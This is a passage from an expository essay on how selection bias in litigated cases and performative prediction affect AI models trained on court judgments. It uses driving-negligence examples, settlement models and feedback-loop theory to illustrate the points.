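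Removing leaks and shortcuts doesn't remove selection on unseen features, so even a model that uses only complaints can learn from a misleading sample.

A more direct experiment is possible in a court that decides most of its cases, such as Taiwan's. Researchers could train one model on all the judgments and another after deleting some of them in the pattern that a settlement model predicts. For example, they could delete most of the cases with lopsided evidence, or most of those the defendant was likely to lose. They could then test both models on judgments from the full range of cases, much as in the experiment with simulated loan officers. The result would show how much a given pattern of settlement worsens a model's forecasts, though it would depend on how closely the deletions resembled real settlements.

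## What decided cases can and cannot show about norms

Selection bias also matters to people who want a *norm* (a standard of what people ought to do) rather than a forecast of what a court will do. A delivery driver who asks a chatbot how fast to drive past a school in fog wants a norm. Anything the chatbot's model learned about careful driving from judgments came from trips that ended in a crash, a lawsuit and a ruling.

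### Rules, results and ordinary conduct

Drivers owe others on the road a duty of care, meaning they must drive as a reasonably careful person would. They must also obey specific rules such as speed limits. A model could learn three things about driving. One is the *rule* a judge states in an opinion, for example that drivers must slow down when they can't see far ahead. Another is the *pattern of results*, meaning which drivers win or lose on which facts. The last is *ordinary conduct*, meaning what drivers do on the great majority of trips, which lead to no dispute.

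Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) gives an example in which the written rule differs from how it is enforced. The posted limit is 55 mph, but drivers can do 60 or even 64 without fear of a ticket. The table assumes that most traffic on this road moves at about 60.

| What a model could learn | On this road | Where it could learn it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | 55 mph | The traffic code, and opinions that restate it |
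| The pattern of results | Trouble starts at about 65 mph | Tickets and judgments |
| Ordinary conduct | About 60 mph | Traffic counts, and hardly any legal text |

Each figure is the right answer to some question, and a driver who asks how fast to go could mean any of them.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later sat on the US Supreme Court, described law in 1897 as a prediction of what courts will do. On that view, predicting outcomes perfectly would amount to knowing the law. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* accepts that ordinary people need such predictions but points out that they are useless to a lawyer in front of a judge, because the judge wants reasons to rule one way or the other, not a prediction of the ruling. A chatbot that drafts legal arguments therefore needs the rule and the reasons for it as well as predictions.

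A model depends on judgments more for some kinds of rule than for others. It can learn a numerical speed limit from the traffic code. But for a time Montana required only that drivers go at a "reasonable and prudent" speed, until a court struck down the law in 1998 as too vague. For a standard like that, or for the duty of care, decided cases are the main official record of what conduct is acceptable, so a skewed set of cases misleads a model most about these standards.

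### Where opinions come from

Judicial opinions come from contested disputes, so they may give a skewed picture of norms. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* borrows an example from the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Cars are at the core of the rule, and bicycles and toy cars are at its fringe. A family arrives in a pickup truck with a picnic, sees the sign and drives somewhere else. The rule has worked, and no lawyer hears about it. A cyclist who thinks the ban doesn't cover bicycles is more likely to end up in court. Accidents that a driver plainly caused also tend to stay out of court, because the insurer normally pays the victim.

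The Supreme Court decided a case like Hart's example in 2005. A worker on the Super Scoop, a huge floating dredge in Boston Harbor, could sue its owners for negligence only if the dredge was a "vessel". The Court held unanimously that it was, though it could hardly move under its own power. It did have a captain and crew. No competent lawyer would dispute that a cruise ship is a vessel, so someone who learned about vessels only from litigation over what counts as one would read about the dredge and never about the cruise ship.

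Schauer and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The Trouble with Cases*, trace the filtering through five stages. Ordinary events are less likely than unusual ones to cause a dispute, ordinary disputes are less likely to become lawsuits, and ordinary lawsuits are more likely to settle. Losing parties are less likely to appeal ordinary verdicts, and courts are less likely to publish opinions in ordinary appeals. These differences multiply across stages. Suppose 1% of events are unusual, and an ordinary event is half as likely as an unusual one to get through each stage. An ordinary event is then 1/32 as likely to reach a published opinion, and unusual events account for about 24% of published opinions.

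Contested disputes over-represent doubtful facts and unusual parties. In Priest and Klein's model, tried cases cluster near the decision standard, which explains the doubtful facts. Schauer and Zeckhauser illustrate the unusual parties with a tobacco company that settles two dozen suits, accepts the verdict in a dozen more, and appeals the one in which the warnings were especially obvious and the smoker kept smoking even after falling ill. The lawyer for a group of smokers does the reverse and appeals for the most sympathetic client. In a class action, where one plaintiff represents many, a sensible lawyer picks a representative at least as likeable as average. Eisenberg and Farber proposed that people who sue may also mind conflict less than others.

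Schauer and Zeckhauser, following a 1992 article by Gillian Hadfield, point out that any legal rule leads some people to obey and others to give up the activity, and that courts see neither group. On the road, these are the drivers who slow right down in fog and those who stop driving at night. The case law therefore leaves out what is probably the best guide to careful driving, which is how these people behave.

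All this is more convincing for appeals than for trial courts. According to *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, low-value routine claims dominate state courts, and the plaintiffs are often companies that sue large numbers of people without lawyers. These cases are mostly easy, and some end in judgments. A model trained on every judgment would therefore learn from plenty of easy cases, but many would be about unpaid debts, and they would contain very little about how people drive when nothing goes wrong.

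### From misled judges to misled models

Schauer's argument in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) is about human readers, and it doesn't carry over to AI models unchanged. It starts from the *availability heuristic*, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. People overestimate the chance of a hurricane if there was one last week. Similarly, a judge who has spent weeks on one crash will tend to assume that other crashes are like it, and may write a rule that suits that crash and fits the others badly.

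Schauer and Zeckhauser distinguish the problem of small samples from the problem of selection. Even if the cases before a judge were drawn at random, one case would be a tiny sample. A language model that has read hundreds of thousands of opinions avoids the small-sample problem but still has the selection problem, because reading more opinions adds only disputes of the kind that reach opinions.

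Selection bias probably makes sound rules look worse than they are. Schauer observes that a rule that gives the right result 99% of the time is usually a good one, but that courts will think badly of it if people litigate only the other 1%. Suppose a rule gives a sensible result in 9,900 of 10,000 events and a bad one in the other 100, and people litigate 60 of the bad results and 20 of the sensible ones. Three quarters of the opinions would then be about bad results. Judges who see those cases may keep adjusting a rule that was already sound, and a model trained on the opinions would learn mostly from examples of the rule failing.

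Selection can also affect the rule a court makes. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the city commissioner in charge of the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued over an advertisement placed in the newspaper by civil rights leaders. The errors were largely trivial, and it was doubtful that the ad had damaged his reputation, but a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court sided with the newspaper and announced that any public official who sues for libel must show with "convincing clarity" that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Schauer and Zeckhauser think the rule would almost certainly have been different if the Court had been deciding a more typical case, such as one in which a newspaper accused a local official of financial misconduct.

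Schauer gives a similar example from 1999, when the Court elaborated on the test for expert witnesses. The expert in that case blamed a manufacturing or design defect for the failure of a tire that was bald and had been badly repaired several times. The Court's rule suited bogus experts, but the Court had no serious data on how common they are.

Neither example shows that its rule is bad, as Schauer acknowledges for the libel rule, and he admits that he may have picked unrepresentative examples of unrepresentative cases. But the examples do show that two kinds of error are possible. A model may misjudge how often officials sue over trivial mistakes, which better sampling could correct. The libel rule itself may also be distorted, and better sampling would not fix that, because a model that states the rule correctly is already right about American law.

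### How many cases are hard?

The size of the problem depends partly on how many decided cases are hard, meaning that the law doesn't clearly determine the result. According to *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, judges usually say that few of their cases are hard. Under the selection models, most should be hard, since the easy ones would already have settled.

According to the same article, Fischman showed in 2021 that the usual indicators, such as how often judges dissent, can't settle the question for appellate courts. Suppose, for example, that judges on the same court disagree in 5% of cases, all of them hard. If they disagree in half of the hard cases, then 10% of all cases are hard. If they disagree in only a tenth of the hard cases, because they think alike or dislike dissenting, then 50% of all cases are hard.

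Newer work measures difficulty in other ways, including judges' own ratings and, in *Limits of Predictability*, the uncertainty of a model's forecast. But a case can be hard to forecast and legally easy. If the injured driver says the van was doing 40 and the company says 28, nobody can be sure who will win, but everybody agrees that the limit was 30. Only doubt about the law makes it harder to learn a norm from the opinion.

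Many legal philosophers think law should guide people's conduct, which it can do only if people can tell in advance what it requires. Stiglitz therefore uses forecasts to measure how well Supreme Court law guides people, treating predictable areas as ones where it guides well. Cases on judicial power were easy to forecast and cases on criminal procedure were difficult, which Stiglitz suggests could mean that discretion governs criminal procedure.

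Selection is another possible explanation, and Stiglitz acknowledges that the incentives to litigate may differ between areas of law. Police officers normally get a warrant when they need one, and those searches rarely produce an argument that reaches the Supreme Court. The rules could be clear to officers in ordinary searches even if the Court's rulings on the few searches it reviews are unpredictable. A researcher who wanted to find out how well the law guides people would have to look at the searches that nobody challenged.

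### Clear statements in unclear cases

A language model could learn norms from legal text better than the argument so far implies, most obviously because judges restate settled rules while they decide doubtful facts. In the van case, the judge would write that the limit was 30 mph, that drivers must adjust their speed to the conditions, and that a company is responsible for its drivers at work, though neither side disputed any of this. The next thirty opinions about van crashes would repeat these rules, so a model would see them many times even though every case was contested.

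This seems right, and it considerably limits the argument about hard cases, especially when the dispute is about facts. When the dispute is about the rule, as with the dredge, the opinion contains arguments on both sides, and a reader may conclude that law is mostly arguable. The American Legal Realists of the 1930s have a reputation for something like this view. Karl Llewellyn, one of the best known, went through the maxims that judges use to interpret statutes and found that nearly every one had an opposite. But *Thinking Like a Lawyer* points out that Llewellyn limited the claim to cases worth fighting over. He said that litigated cases are to disputes as a whole what "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" is to normal life.

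Repeated statements of a rule also don't show how people ordinarily behave. A court can state that drivers must adjust to fog without indicating that most drivers do.

### Statutes, textbooks and contracts

Unlike most outcome predictors, a general language model is also trained on statutes, textbooks, contracts and safety manuals. The traffic code applies to drivers who obey it as well as those who don't, and a driving manual mostly describes safe driving. This is probably the strongest reason to expect that a chatbot has learned how people should drive.

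Some of those other sources also have selection problems. American law students learn from casebooks, whose editors choose hard cases because they make good teaching material. News reports concentrate on extraordinary verdicts. Schauer and Zeckhauser give the example of the customer who won a large award from McDonald's over a hot coffee spill. Many people have heard of that case, but far fewer know of the coffee lawsuits that judges dismissed, and news reports don't cover the billions of cups that hurt no one.

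Legislatures respond to striking events too. Megan's Law, which requires released sex offenders to register with local authorities, is named after a murdered child, and Schauer and Zeckhauser list other statutes named after victims. But a legislature can commission a survey of the whole field before it votes, which an appeals court has almost no means of doing. Contracts are perhaps the best record of arrangements people made without a dispute. But lawyers write them with disputes in mind, and a clause about late delivery doesn't show how often suppliers deliver late or whether customers let it pass.

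### Cases near the line

Priest and Klein's model suggests that close cases are the most useful for finding the boundary of a norm. This is an inference from their model, not an experimental result.

A reader who didn't know the 30 mph limit in the van example could estimate it from judgments that record the van's speed and who won. If the plaintiff lost at 15 mph and won at 50, the limit could be anywhere between the two, but a loss at 29 and a win at 31 would locate it to within 2 mph. Disputes this close to the limit are especially likely to go to trial. In the earlier speeding example, where the parties' errors were 1 mph, about 22% of disputes exactly at the limit went to trial, compared with 3% of all disputes. Disputes at the limit are therefore about seven times as common among trials as among all disputes, and a hundred judgments would locate the limit roughly as well as seven hundred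 disputes chosen at random. If the parties' errors are 5 mph, the advantage is less than twofold.

The same judgments would mislead the reader about how often vans speed. With errors of 1 mph, the van was over the limit in about 41% of trials but only 16% of disputes, and presumably in an even smaller share of trips that ended without a crash. So a model trained on judgments may learn where the limit lies but overestimate how often drivers exceed it. It might correctly tell our driver that 31 mph past the school is too fast, but wrongly tell her that nearly half of van drivers speed there.

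Using facts that a judge wrote up after deciding a case spoils a forecast of the outcome, because the parties didn't have those facts. But a model needs them to learn a rule, since the rule connects what the judge found with what the judge ordered. A judge who shades the facts to fit the result would make that connection somewhat less clear.

The reply relies on trials clustering near the line, as they do when both sides are guessing about the same facts. If one side has private information, as in Bebchuk's model, the tried cases can fall mostly on one side of the line and far from it. The duty of care is also much more complicated than a speed limit. It depends on fog, a nearby school, the load and how long the driver has been awake, and a few thousand judgments will include few examples of most combinations. Finally, the example has a single fixed line, whereas courts sometimes move theirs.

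### Which rules come back to court

Courts change rules while applying them. Mr Henningsen, a car buyer, had signed away his warranty, and the existing rule bound him to what he signed. In 1960 the New Jersey Supreme Court created an exception for unfair consumer contracts, and he won. Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century English judge, said that the common law (law that judges develop case by case) "works itself pure" through such corrections. Courts can make these corrections only when suitable cases reach them, so selection also affects which rules change.

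Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that the mix of cases reaching judgment favours *repeat players*, such as insurers and landlords, who go to court often and care about future cases as well as the current one. They can settle the cases that might produce a bad precedent and fight the ones likely to produce a good one. Suppose our injured driver's lawyer wants a court to rule that van companies must fit speed limiters. The most the driver can win is $90,000. But if the ruling would add $500 to the cost of each of the insurer's next 2,000 claims, it would cost the insurer $1 million, and avoiding a 20% risk of that is worth $200,000. The insurer could offer the driver $150,000 and be better off. She has no stake in future cases, so she will probably accept, and the court will never rule on speed limiters in her case.

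If this happens regularly, the published rules will be more favourable to insurers than the rules judges would have made from a random set of cases. A model can't detect this bias from the opinions. As the tobacco example shows, lawyers who represent injured people can also be repeat players, so the published rules may favour injured people where those lawyers are better organised.

Hylton's *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution* (2005) reviews economists' main theories of how litigation changes the law over time. Paul Rubin argued in 1977 that the law tends towards efficient rules even if judges don't aim for them. The losers under an inefficient rule lose more than the winners gain, so they have more reason to keep litigating until a court reverses it. Others replied that the law comes to favour whichever group is better at organising and paying for lawsuits, whether or not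 its preferred rule is efficient. George Priest argued in 1980 that litigated cases are too close to call, so new rulings move a standard in unpredictable directions, with no steady trend.

How to interpret a set of opinions depends on which of these theories is right. If Rubin is right, a rule that rarely appears in recent cases is probably a good one that nobody has much reason to attack, and a rule with hundreds of recent opinions may be in trouble. A language model's training data contains far more text about the second rule, but that isn't evidence that the second rule is the better guide to conduct.

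Hylton adds a way for the law to appear to drift without any judge intending it. The historian Morton Horwitz had claimed that American judges in the early nineteenth century shaped negligence law to subsidise the railroads. Hylton suggests instead that the railroads knew whether they had been careless and the people suing them did not, so careless railroads tended to settle, while careful ones stayed in court and won. Similarly, in the earlier example of the 80% and 20% van companies, if 100 of the 20% companies went to trial, courts would find about 80 not liable and 20 liable. A reader would find four descriptions of acceptable driving for each description of carelessness, and could easily conclude that the judges favoured the companies.

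Hylton sees some good in this, because the winning companies reveal in court what precautions they took, and that private information becomes part of the law. The information would also be useful to a model, as long as the model didn't treat the win rate as evidence of how careful companies are.

A random sample of disputes would not necessarily produce better rules. If close cases are the most useful for deciding where to draw a legal line, a court that heard only ordinary cases would have little help in drawing it.

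Precedent makes the effects of bad selection harder to undo. Schauer notes that a mistaken ruling binds later courts to some extent and spreads into neighbouring areas of law, so a court needs a suitable new case, and some determination, to correct it. According to Stiglitz, the cases with the most potential to update the law are often likely to fail under the current rule, which makes them among the most likely to settle.

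### Law as a source of values for AI

Some researchers want to use law to decide how AI systems should behave. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes designing systems to comply with legal rules, adapting lawyers' methods of interpreting texts, and borrowing legal concepts to make AI systems more trustworthy. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build AI agents to refuse to break certain laws. Selection bias is a limited problem for both proposals when the laws are clear statutes. It is more serious when an agent has to apply a standard such as reasonable care, because the agent would then rely most on court judgments.

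John Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2022) went further and treated legal text, including court opinions, as a source of information about human values. Nay's later experiment, *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), turned American court opinions into thousands of test questions about fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone who manages another person's affairs to act in that person's interest. A model from 2020 was right 27% of the time, worse than guessing, while two later OpenAI models scored 73% and 78%. Current models would very likely do better.

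The test questions all come from conduct that led to a court opinion, so a high score shows that a model can sort disputed behaviour roughly as judges do. It is weaker evidence that the model can judge ordinary conduct, such as a financial adviser returning a client's call and disclosing a fee without being asked. A companion test could have working advisers describe routine decisions that nobody complained about, mix these with the court cases, and check whether the model finds violations in the routine decisions. A model biased by the selection of cases that reach court would wrongly accuse too many advisers.

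## Theory of predictions that change their own training data

When parties settle because of a model's forecast, their case is missing from the judgments used to train the next version. Machine-learning researchers use the term *performative prediction* for predictions that change the data on which developers later train and test the model.

### Data that depend on the model

Ordinary machine-learning theory assumes a fixed source of data. The developer collects examples from it, picks the model with the smallest average error, and expects new examples to resemble the old ones. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption. They write θ for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people act on that model's forecasts. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error, or loss, on a case z,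 then its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a developer who changes the model changes both the forecasts and the cases.

Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and it also applies to courts. Suppose that before anyone uses a model, plaintiffs win 70% of cases in which the police blamed the van's driver and 30% of the others. Judges then start to see forecasts and lean slightly towards them. For every ten points a forecast is above or below 50%, the plaintiff's chance of winning rises or falls by two points. A model trained on the old judgments forecasts 70% where the police blamed the driver, and plaintiffs now win 74% of those cases.

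A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data its own use produced would leave it unchanged. Here the stable model forecasts 75%, because plaintiffs then win 70 + 0.2 × 25 = 75% of the cases. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. With squared error as the loss, the optimal model forecasts 83%. This forecast is too high, since plaintiffs then win about 77% of the cases, but lopsided outcomes are easier to forecast, so the average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model.

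Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call these two ways of being accurate *learning* and *steering*. Learning means fitting the data as they are, and steering means using the model in a way that makes the data easier to predict. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data produced by using a stable model give no reason to replace it, even if another model would have a lower loss if it were used instead.

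*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) works out how far steering can go when the outcome is a yes or a no. Suppose plaintiffs would win 60% of some kind of case, and rulings move 40% of the way to whatever the model forecasts. If the model forecasts 60%, plaintiffs win 60% and the average squared error is 0.240. The lowest possible error, 0.232, comes from forecasting 80%, which makes plaintiffs win 68%. If rulings moved at least half of the way, the model would minimize its error by forecasting a certain win in every kind of case that plaintiffs would otherwise win more than half the time.

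Ordinary retraining would leave the forecast at 60% in this example. So a developer who knew how judges reacted to a legal predictor and trained it for the best score after release could do more harm than one who ignored the reaction. The comparison reverses if outcomes move away from forecasts, for instance because the favoured side prepares less. In the one-round version of their model, ordinary retraining then has the larger error and shifts outcomes more.

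### When retraining settles down

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining on the newest cases. Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which this leads to a stable model. It uses three constants:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, is the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The size of a shift is its earth mover's distance, the least movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other.
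- β, the *smoothness*, limits how much a change in a case or in the parameters can change the slope of the loss, which is what training follows.
- γ, the *strong convexity*, is the least curvature of the loss. If γ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best parameters, so a small change in the data can't move them far.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance from it by at most εβ/γ. In the police report example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so each round removes 80% of the gap. The forecast goes from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, then 74.96%. The stable model may not be optimal, but Perdomo and colleagues also proved that it is within 2Lε/γ of the optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in a case.

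If any of the conditions fails, there are examples in which retraining never settles. A later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), adds that even when all of them hold, retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit, so developers stop once the updates are small enough. The loss of a neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't cover predictors built on language models. Retraining them may still settle, but this proof gives no reason to expect it.

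Outcomes in litigation can also jump suddenly as the forecast changes, and then there may be no forecast that comes true once published. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts were bound to fail because people would react to them. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that some forecast will come true even after publication, provided that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. On a graph of outcome against forecast, with both running from 0 to 100%, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge has to meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

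An insurer's policy can make the plaintiffs' win rate jump when the forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose that claims of one kind all look alike to the model, and that plaintiffs would win 60% of them if courts decided them all. When the forecast is 50% or more, insurers look closely and pay the strong claims, so only weaker ones reach judgment and plaintiffs win 30%. When the forecast is below 50%, insurers fight every claim and plaintiffs win 60%. If developers keep retraining the model on the latest judgments, its forecast will alternate between 60% and 30% indefinitely, because no forecast matches the win rate it produces.

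Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give a real example of such a jump. Schools in Wisconsin offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. Farina and Perdomo explain that a single stable model may not exist in such settings, and that one can be infeasible to compute even when reactions are smooth. But they prove that a mixture of models can be stable however people react. The developer keeps all the versions that a suitable learning procedure produces and picks one at random for each use. The mixture is stable in the sense that no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

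One suitable procedure is to train on all past data, not just the latest round. In the insurer example, if every round supplied equally many judgments, the model's forecast would stay close to 50%. It would be just above 50% about a third of the time, and plaintiffs would win half of the judgments on average. The forecast would no longer swing widely, but it would still be about ten points below the 60% that plaintiffs would win if courts decided every claim. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to data that depend on every model used so far. This version suits courts better, because a precedent remains after developers have replaced the model that influenced it.

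### Three routes into the court record

Forecasts can change which disputes people file, which they settle, and what judges decide. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, sorts feedback loops into types, three of which match these effects.

| Route | What the forecast changes | Type of loop | What the next judgments contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Which claims lawyers take | Sampling loop: some groups shrink or vanish from the data | Nothing on claims that lawyers turned down |
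| Settlement | Whether a court rules at all | Model loop: earlier predictions decide which outcomes developers see | Outcomes for a different selection of disputes |
| Judging | How the court rules | Outcome loop: the decision alters the result itself | Rulings that forecasts have already influenced |

When forecasts affect which claims lawyers file, mistakes that make a claim look weak last longer than mistakes that make it look strong. Suppose plaintiffs would win 40% of a new kind of claim, and lawyers accept it only if the forecast is above one third. After ten judgments, there is a 38% chance that plaintiffs have won three or fewer through bad luck. The model then forecasts 30% or less, lawyers stop bringing the claim, and no new judgments arrive to correct the forecast. If plaintiffs had been lucky instead, lawyers would have kept bringing the claim, and later judgments would have pulled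 the forecast down. Lawyers may also game a model by using words that raise the forecast in weak complaints too, until those words stop predicting anything.

A forecast that affects whether parties settle also affects whether there is a judgment to record, but it need not change who would have won. This is the selective labels problem again, except that the model now influences which labels are missing.

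A forecast shown to judges can make itself true by influencing their rulings. According to Stiglitz, Chief Justice John Roberts worried in March 2026 that it might take a judge "a great deal of courage" to rule against a confident forecast. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, explain why such a forecast is hard to detect. In their example, an employment office withholds good training from people with a high predicted risk of staying unemployed. Those people do stay unemployed, so the model looks accurate after release, but for the wrong reason. Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting what would happen under each possible decision, instead of what will happen given the decisions officials usually make. The equivalent for courts is a forecast of how a judge would rule without seeing a forecast. Developers could train such a model only if some judges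 kept deciding cases without forecasts.

These routes also look different in the data. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish *covariate shift*, where the mix of cases changes, from *concept shift*, where the same facts start to lead to different outcomes. Judges who follow forecasts cause a real concept shift. Settlement doesn't change how judges rule on given facts, but if it depends on features missing from the data, it can look like a concept shift, and a developer may mistake it for a change in the law.

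### A second round of the 1,000 disputes

The hypothetical 1,000 claims against van companies show how large this false change can be. In the first round, plaintiffs won 39% of the judgments, although they would have won 20% if every dispute had gone to judgment. Suppose another 1,000 disputes with the same mix arise after forecasts come into use.

The forecasts might mainly help settle clear disputes, by convincing an overconfident party that its case is hopeless. Courts would then decide 1% of clear disputes instead of 5%. Or the forecasts might mainly help settle even disputes. Two sides who each expected to win would both see a forecast of 50%, stop disagreeing about their chances and settle. Courts would then decide 20% of even disputes instead of 50%.

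| | Sure wins decided | Sure losses decided | Even disputes decided | All judgments | Plaintiff win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 5 | 35 | 100 | 140 | 39% |
| Second round, fewer clear disputes | 1 | 7 | 100 | 108 | 47% |
| Second round, fewer even disputes | 5 | 35 | 40 | 80 | 31% |

The law and the disputes are the same in all three rows. Someone who followed the win rate from year to year would conclude that courts had become friendlier to plaintiffs in one case and more hostile to them in the other.

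Whether retraining helps depends on whether the records identify each dispute's group. If they do, the model forecasts 100%, 0% and 50% in both rounds, and the change in settlement only reduces the number of examples. If they don't, retraining on fewer clear disputes moves the forecast from 39% to 47%. If the parties keep reacting in the same way, plaintiffs will also win 47% of the next round's judgments, so the model is stable and looks perfectly calibrated even though its forecast is further from 20% than before. Retraining on fewer even disputes moves the forecast to 31%, which happens to be closer to 20%.

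Reweighting the judgments can go wrong in the same way if the weights are out of date. In the second round, the first-round weights (20 for a clear judgment, 2 for an even one) give a win rate of 33% if there are fewer clear disputes and 16% if there are fewer even ones. The developer must recalculate how many disputes of each kind went undecided whenever the parties' habits change.

Retraining does correct for changes in how courts rule, as long as enough of the affected disputes still reach judges. If a new precedent raised plaintiffs' chances in even disputes from 50% to 80%, they would win about 80 of the 100 even disputes that courts decided, and a model that could identify the group would learn the new rate at the next update.

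The convergence theorem assumes that the developer sees how every case ends, so it doesn't apply when outcomes are missing. Valdrighi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for their method, which trains on a worst case for the missing outcomes. After enough rounds, the trained model stays within κ/(1 − η) of the stable model that complete data would give, where η is εβ/γ and κ is the largest error that the missing outcomes can cause in one round. κ falls if fewer outcomes are missing, or if the developer can narrow the range of possible values for those that are.

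In their simulated lending market, they narrowed the range by assuming that similar applicants repay at similar rates. After 400 rounds, the repayment rates of rejected applicants were uncertain by only about 8 percentage points on average. A rival method that reused data from earlier rounds but didn't deal with the missing outcomes did almost no better than training on accepted applicants alone. The assumption is harder to defend in litigation, where two claims with similar files may have ended differently because of something that isn't in either file. A lender can test the assumption by accepting a few applicants at random, but nobody can force randomly chosen disputes to trial.

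#### Fewer judgments, larger errors

Losing judgments also makes estimates noisier, but the number lost is a poor guide to how much noisier. Suppose the records show whether a dispute was clear or even, but not which side a clear dispute favoured, and the developer uses up-to-date weights. In the first round, the estimated win rate for all disputes has a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points. If fewer even disputes reach judgment in the second round, courts issue 60 fewer judgments, but the standard error rises only to 4.5 points. If fewer clear disputes reach judgment instead, courts issue only 32 fewer judgments, but the standard error rises to 9.4 points, because eight judgments now represent 800 clear disputes.

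Forecasts for rare groups suffer most. Five wins in five sure-win judgments are hard to reconcile with a true chance of winning below about 55%, but a single win rules out almost nothing. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining on finite samples ends up near the stable model, provided that ε is below half the earlier limit and each round supplies enough fresh cases. The number of cases their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of recorded features, and the proof doesn't cover a supply of cases that shrinks because the model is working.

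### When parties buy a forecast

How many cases settle before judgment depends partly on who obtains forecasts and whether they share them. *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* (Gans, 2024) presents a bargaining model of these choices. In the model, a single firm sells a forecast of the trial's outcome that is always right. Either party can buy it and then decide whether to show it to the other, who can trust that it is genuine.

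A buyer will show the other side a favourable forecast and hide an unfavourable one. But if the driver knows that the van company has bought a forecast and the company doesn't show it to her, she can infer that she is going to win. So both sides learn the outcome, whichever of them buys the forecast.

Suppose the driver would be awarded $100,000 if she won, a trial would cost her $5,000 and the company $35,000, and both sides put her chance of winning at 50%. Gans assumes that the parties split equally what they save by avoiding a trial, so without a forecast they settle for $65,000. If the company bought the forecast, it would pay her $115,000 when she was sure to win (more than the award, because it still saves the cost of a trial) and nothing when she was sure to lose. Its average payment would be $57,500, so the forecast is worth $7,500 to the company.

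If the forecast costs $5,000, however, they can do better by settling for $60,000 before the company buys it and sharing the fee they save. Nobody buys the forecast, but the driver gets $5,000 less because the company could have bought it. Gans concludes that parties with the same expectations won't pay for forecasts case by case, and that sellers will offer subscriptions instead, as legal technology firms generally do. A subscription can be valuable to a law firm because the firm doesn't know which side it will represent in future disputes.

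The result changes if the parties disagree about the driver's chance of winning. Suppose she puts it at 60% and the company puts it at 10%. The disagreement is worth $50,000 and a trial would cost them $40,000 in total, so without a forecast they go to court. The company would now pay up to $33,500 for the forecast and the driver up to $14,000, so only the company buys it at a price between those amounts. If the forecast is that she will lose, the company shows it to her and she drops the claim. Otherwise the company pays her $115,000, and in both cases the dispute ends without a court ruling.

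In this model, people buy forecasts in exactly the disputes that divergent expectations would have sent to trial, so a perfect predictor would leave itself no new judgments to train on. Real forecasts are imperfect, and Gans notes that the model also leaves out private information. A predictor that works from court filings has no access to what the van's driver remembers about the speedometer, so it can't end a dispute that depends on that memory. If forecasts resolve honest disagreements but not disputes over private information, later judgments will increasingly come from cases in which one side knew something the file doesn't show, and those cases are the hardest for a predictor to learn from.

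### Whether prediction could freeze the law

Some critics think that even a predictor with perfect data and no technical faults would do harm by discouraging people from bringing the cases that change the law. Alexander's example is *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, a 2005 California Supreme Court case. Emily B. wanted child support from her former partner, Elisa B., for twins Emily had conceived by artificial insemination during their relationship. The governing statute referred to a mother and a father, and California had no precedent for such a claim. The court reasoned by analogy from cases about non-biological fathers, non-biological mothers and a woman who had raised her half-brother as her son, and created a rule that required Elisa to pay.

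Alexander doubts that an outcome predictor would have foreseen this, and expects that it would have given Emily's claim a very low score. A lawyer who relied on the score might have turned her away. Part of the argument is that machine learning is bad at analogy, and that part has aged, since current language models are much better at it than the tools of a few years ago. (Asking one about Emily's claim would prove little, because it has probably read the decision. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 2005.)

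The rest of the argument applies even to a good model. If courts accept one in five claims that ask them to extend a statute in this way, a well-calibrated model would give each a 20% chance, and a lawyer who is paid only for winning might sensibly decline them all. The lawyer's calculation leaves out the value of a new rule to other families in the same position.

Alexander calls the result a "super stare decisis", after the principle that courts follow precedent. Lawyers would bring only the kinds of claim that had succeeded before, courts would rule on those, and the models would train on the rulings. The law would become what Alexander calls *endogenous*, shaped only by its own past rulings. As an example of what could be lost, Alexander cites sexual harassment law, which the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon helped create by arguing that harassment was a form of sex discrimination, which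 American employment law already banned.

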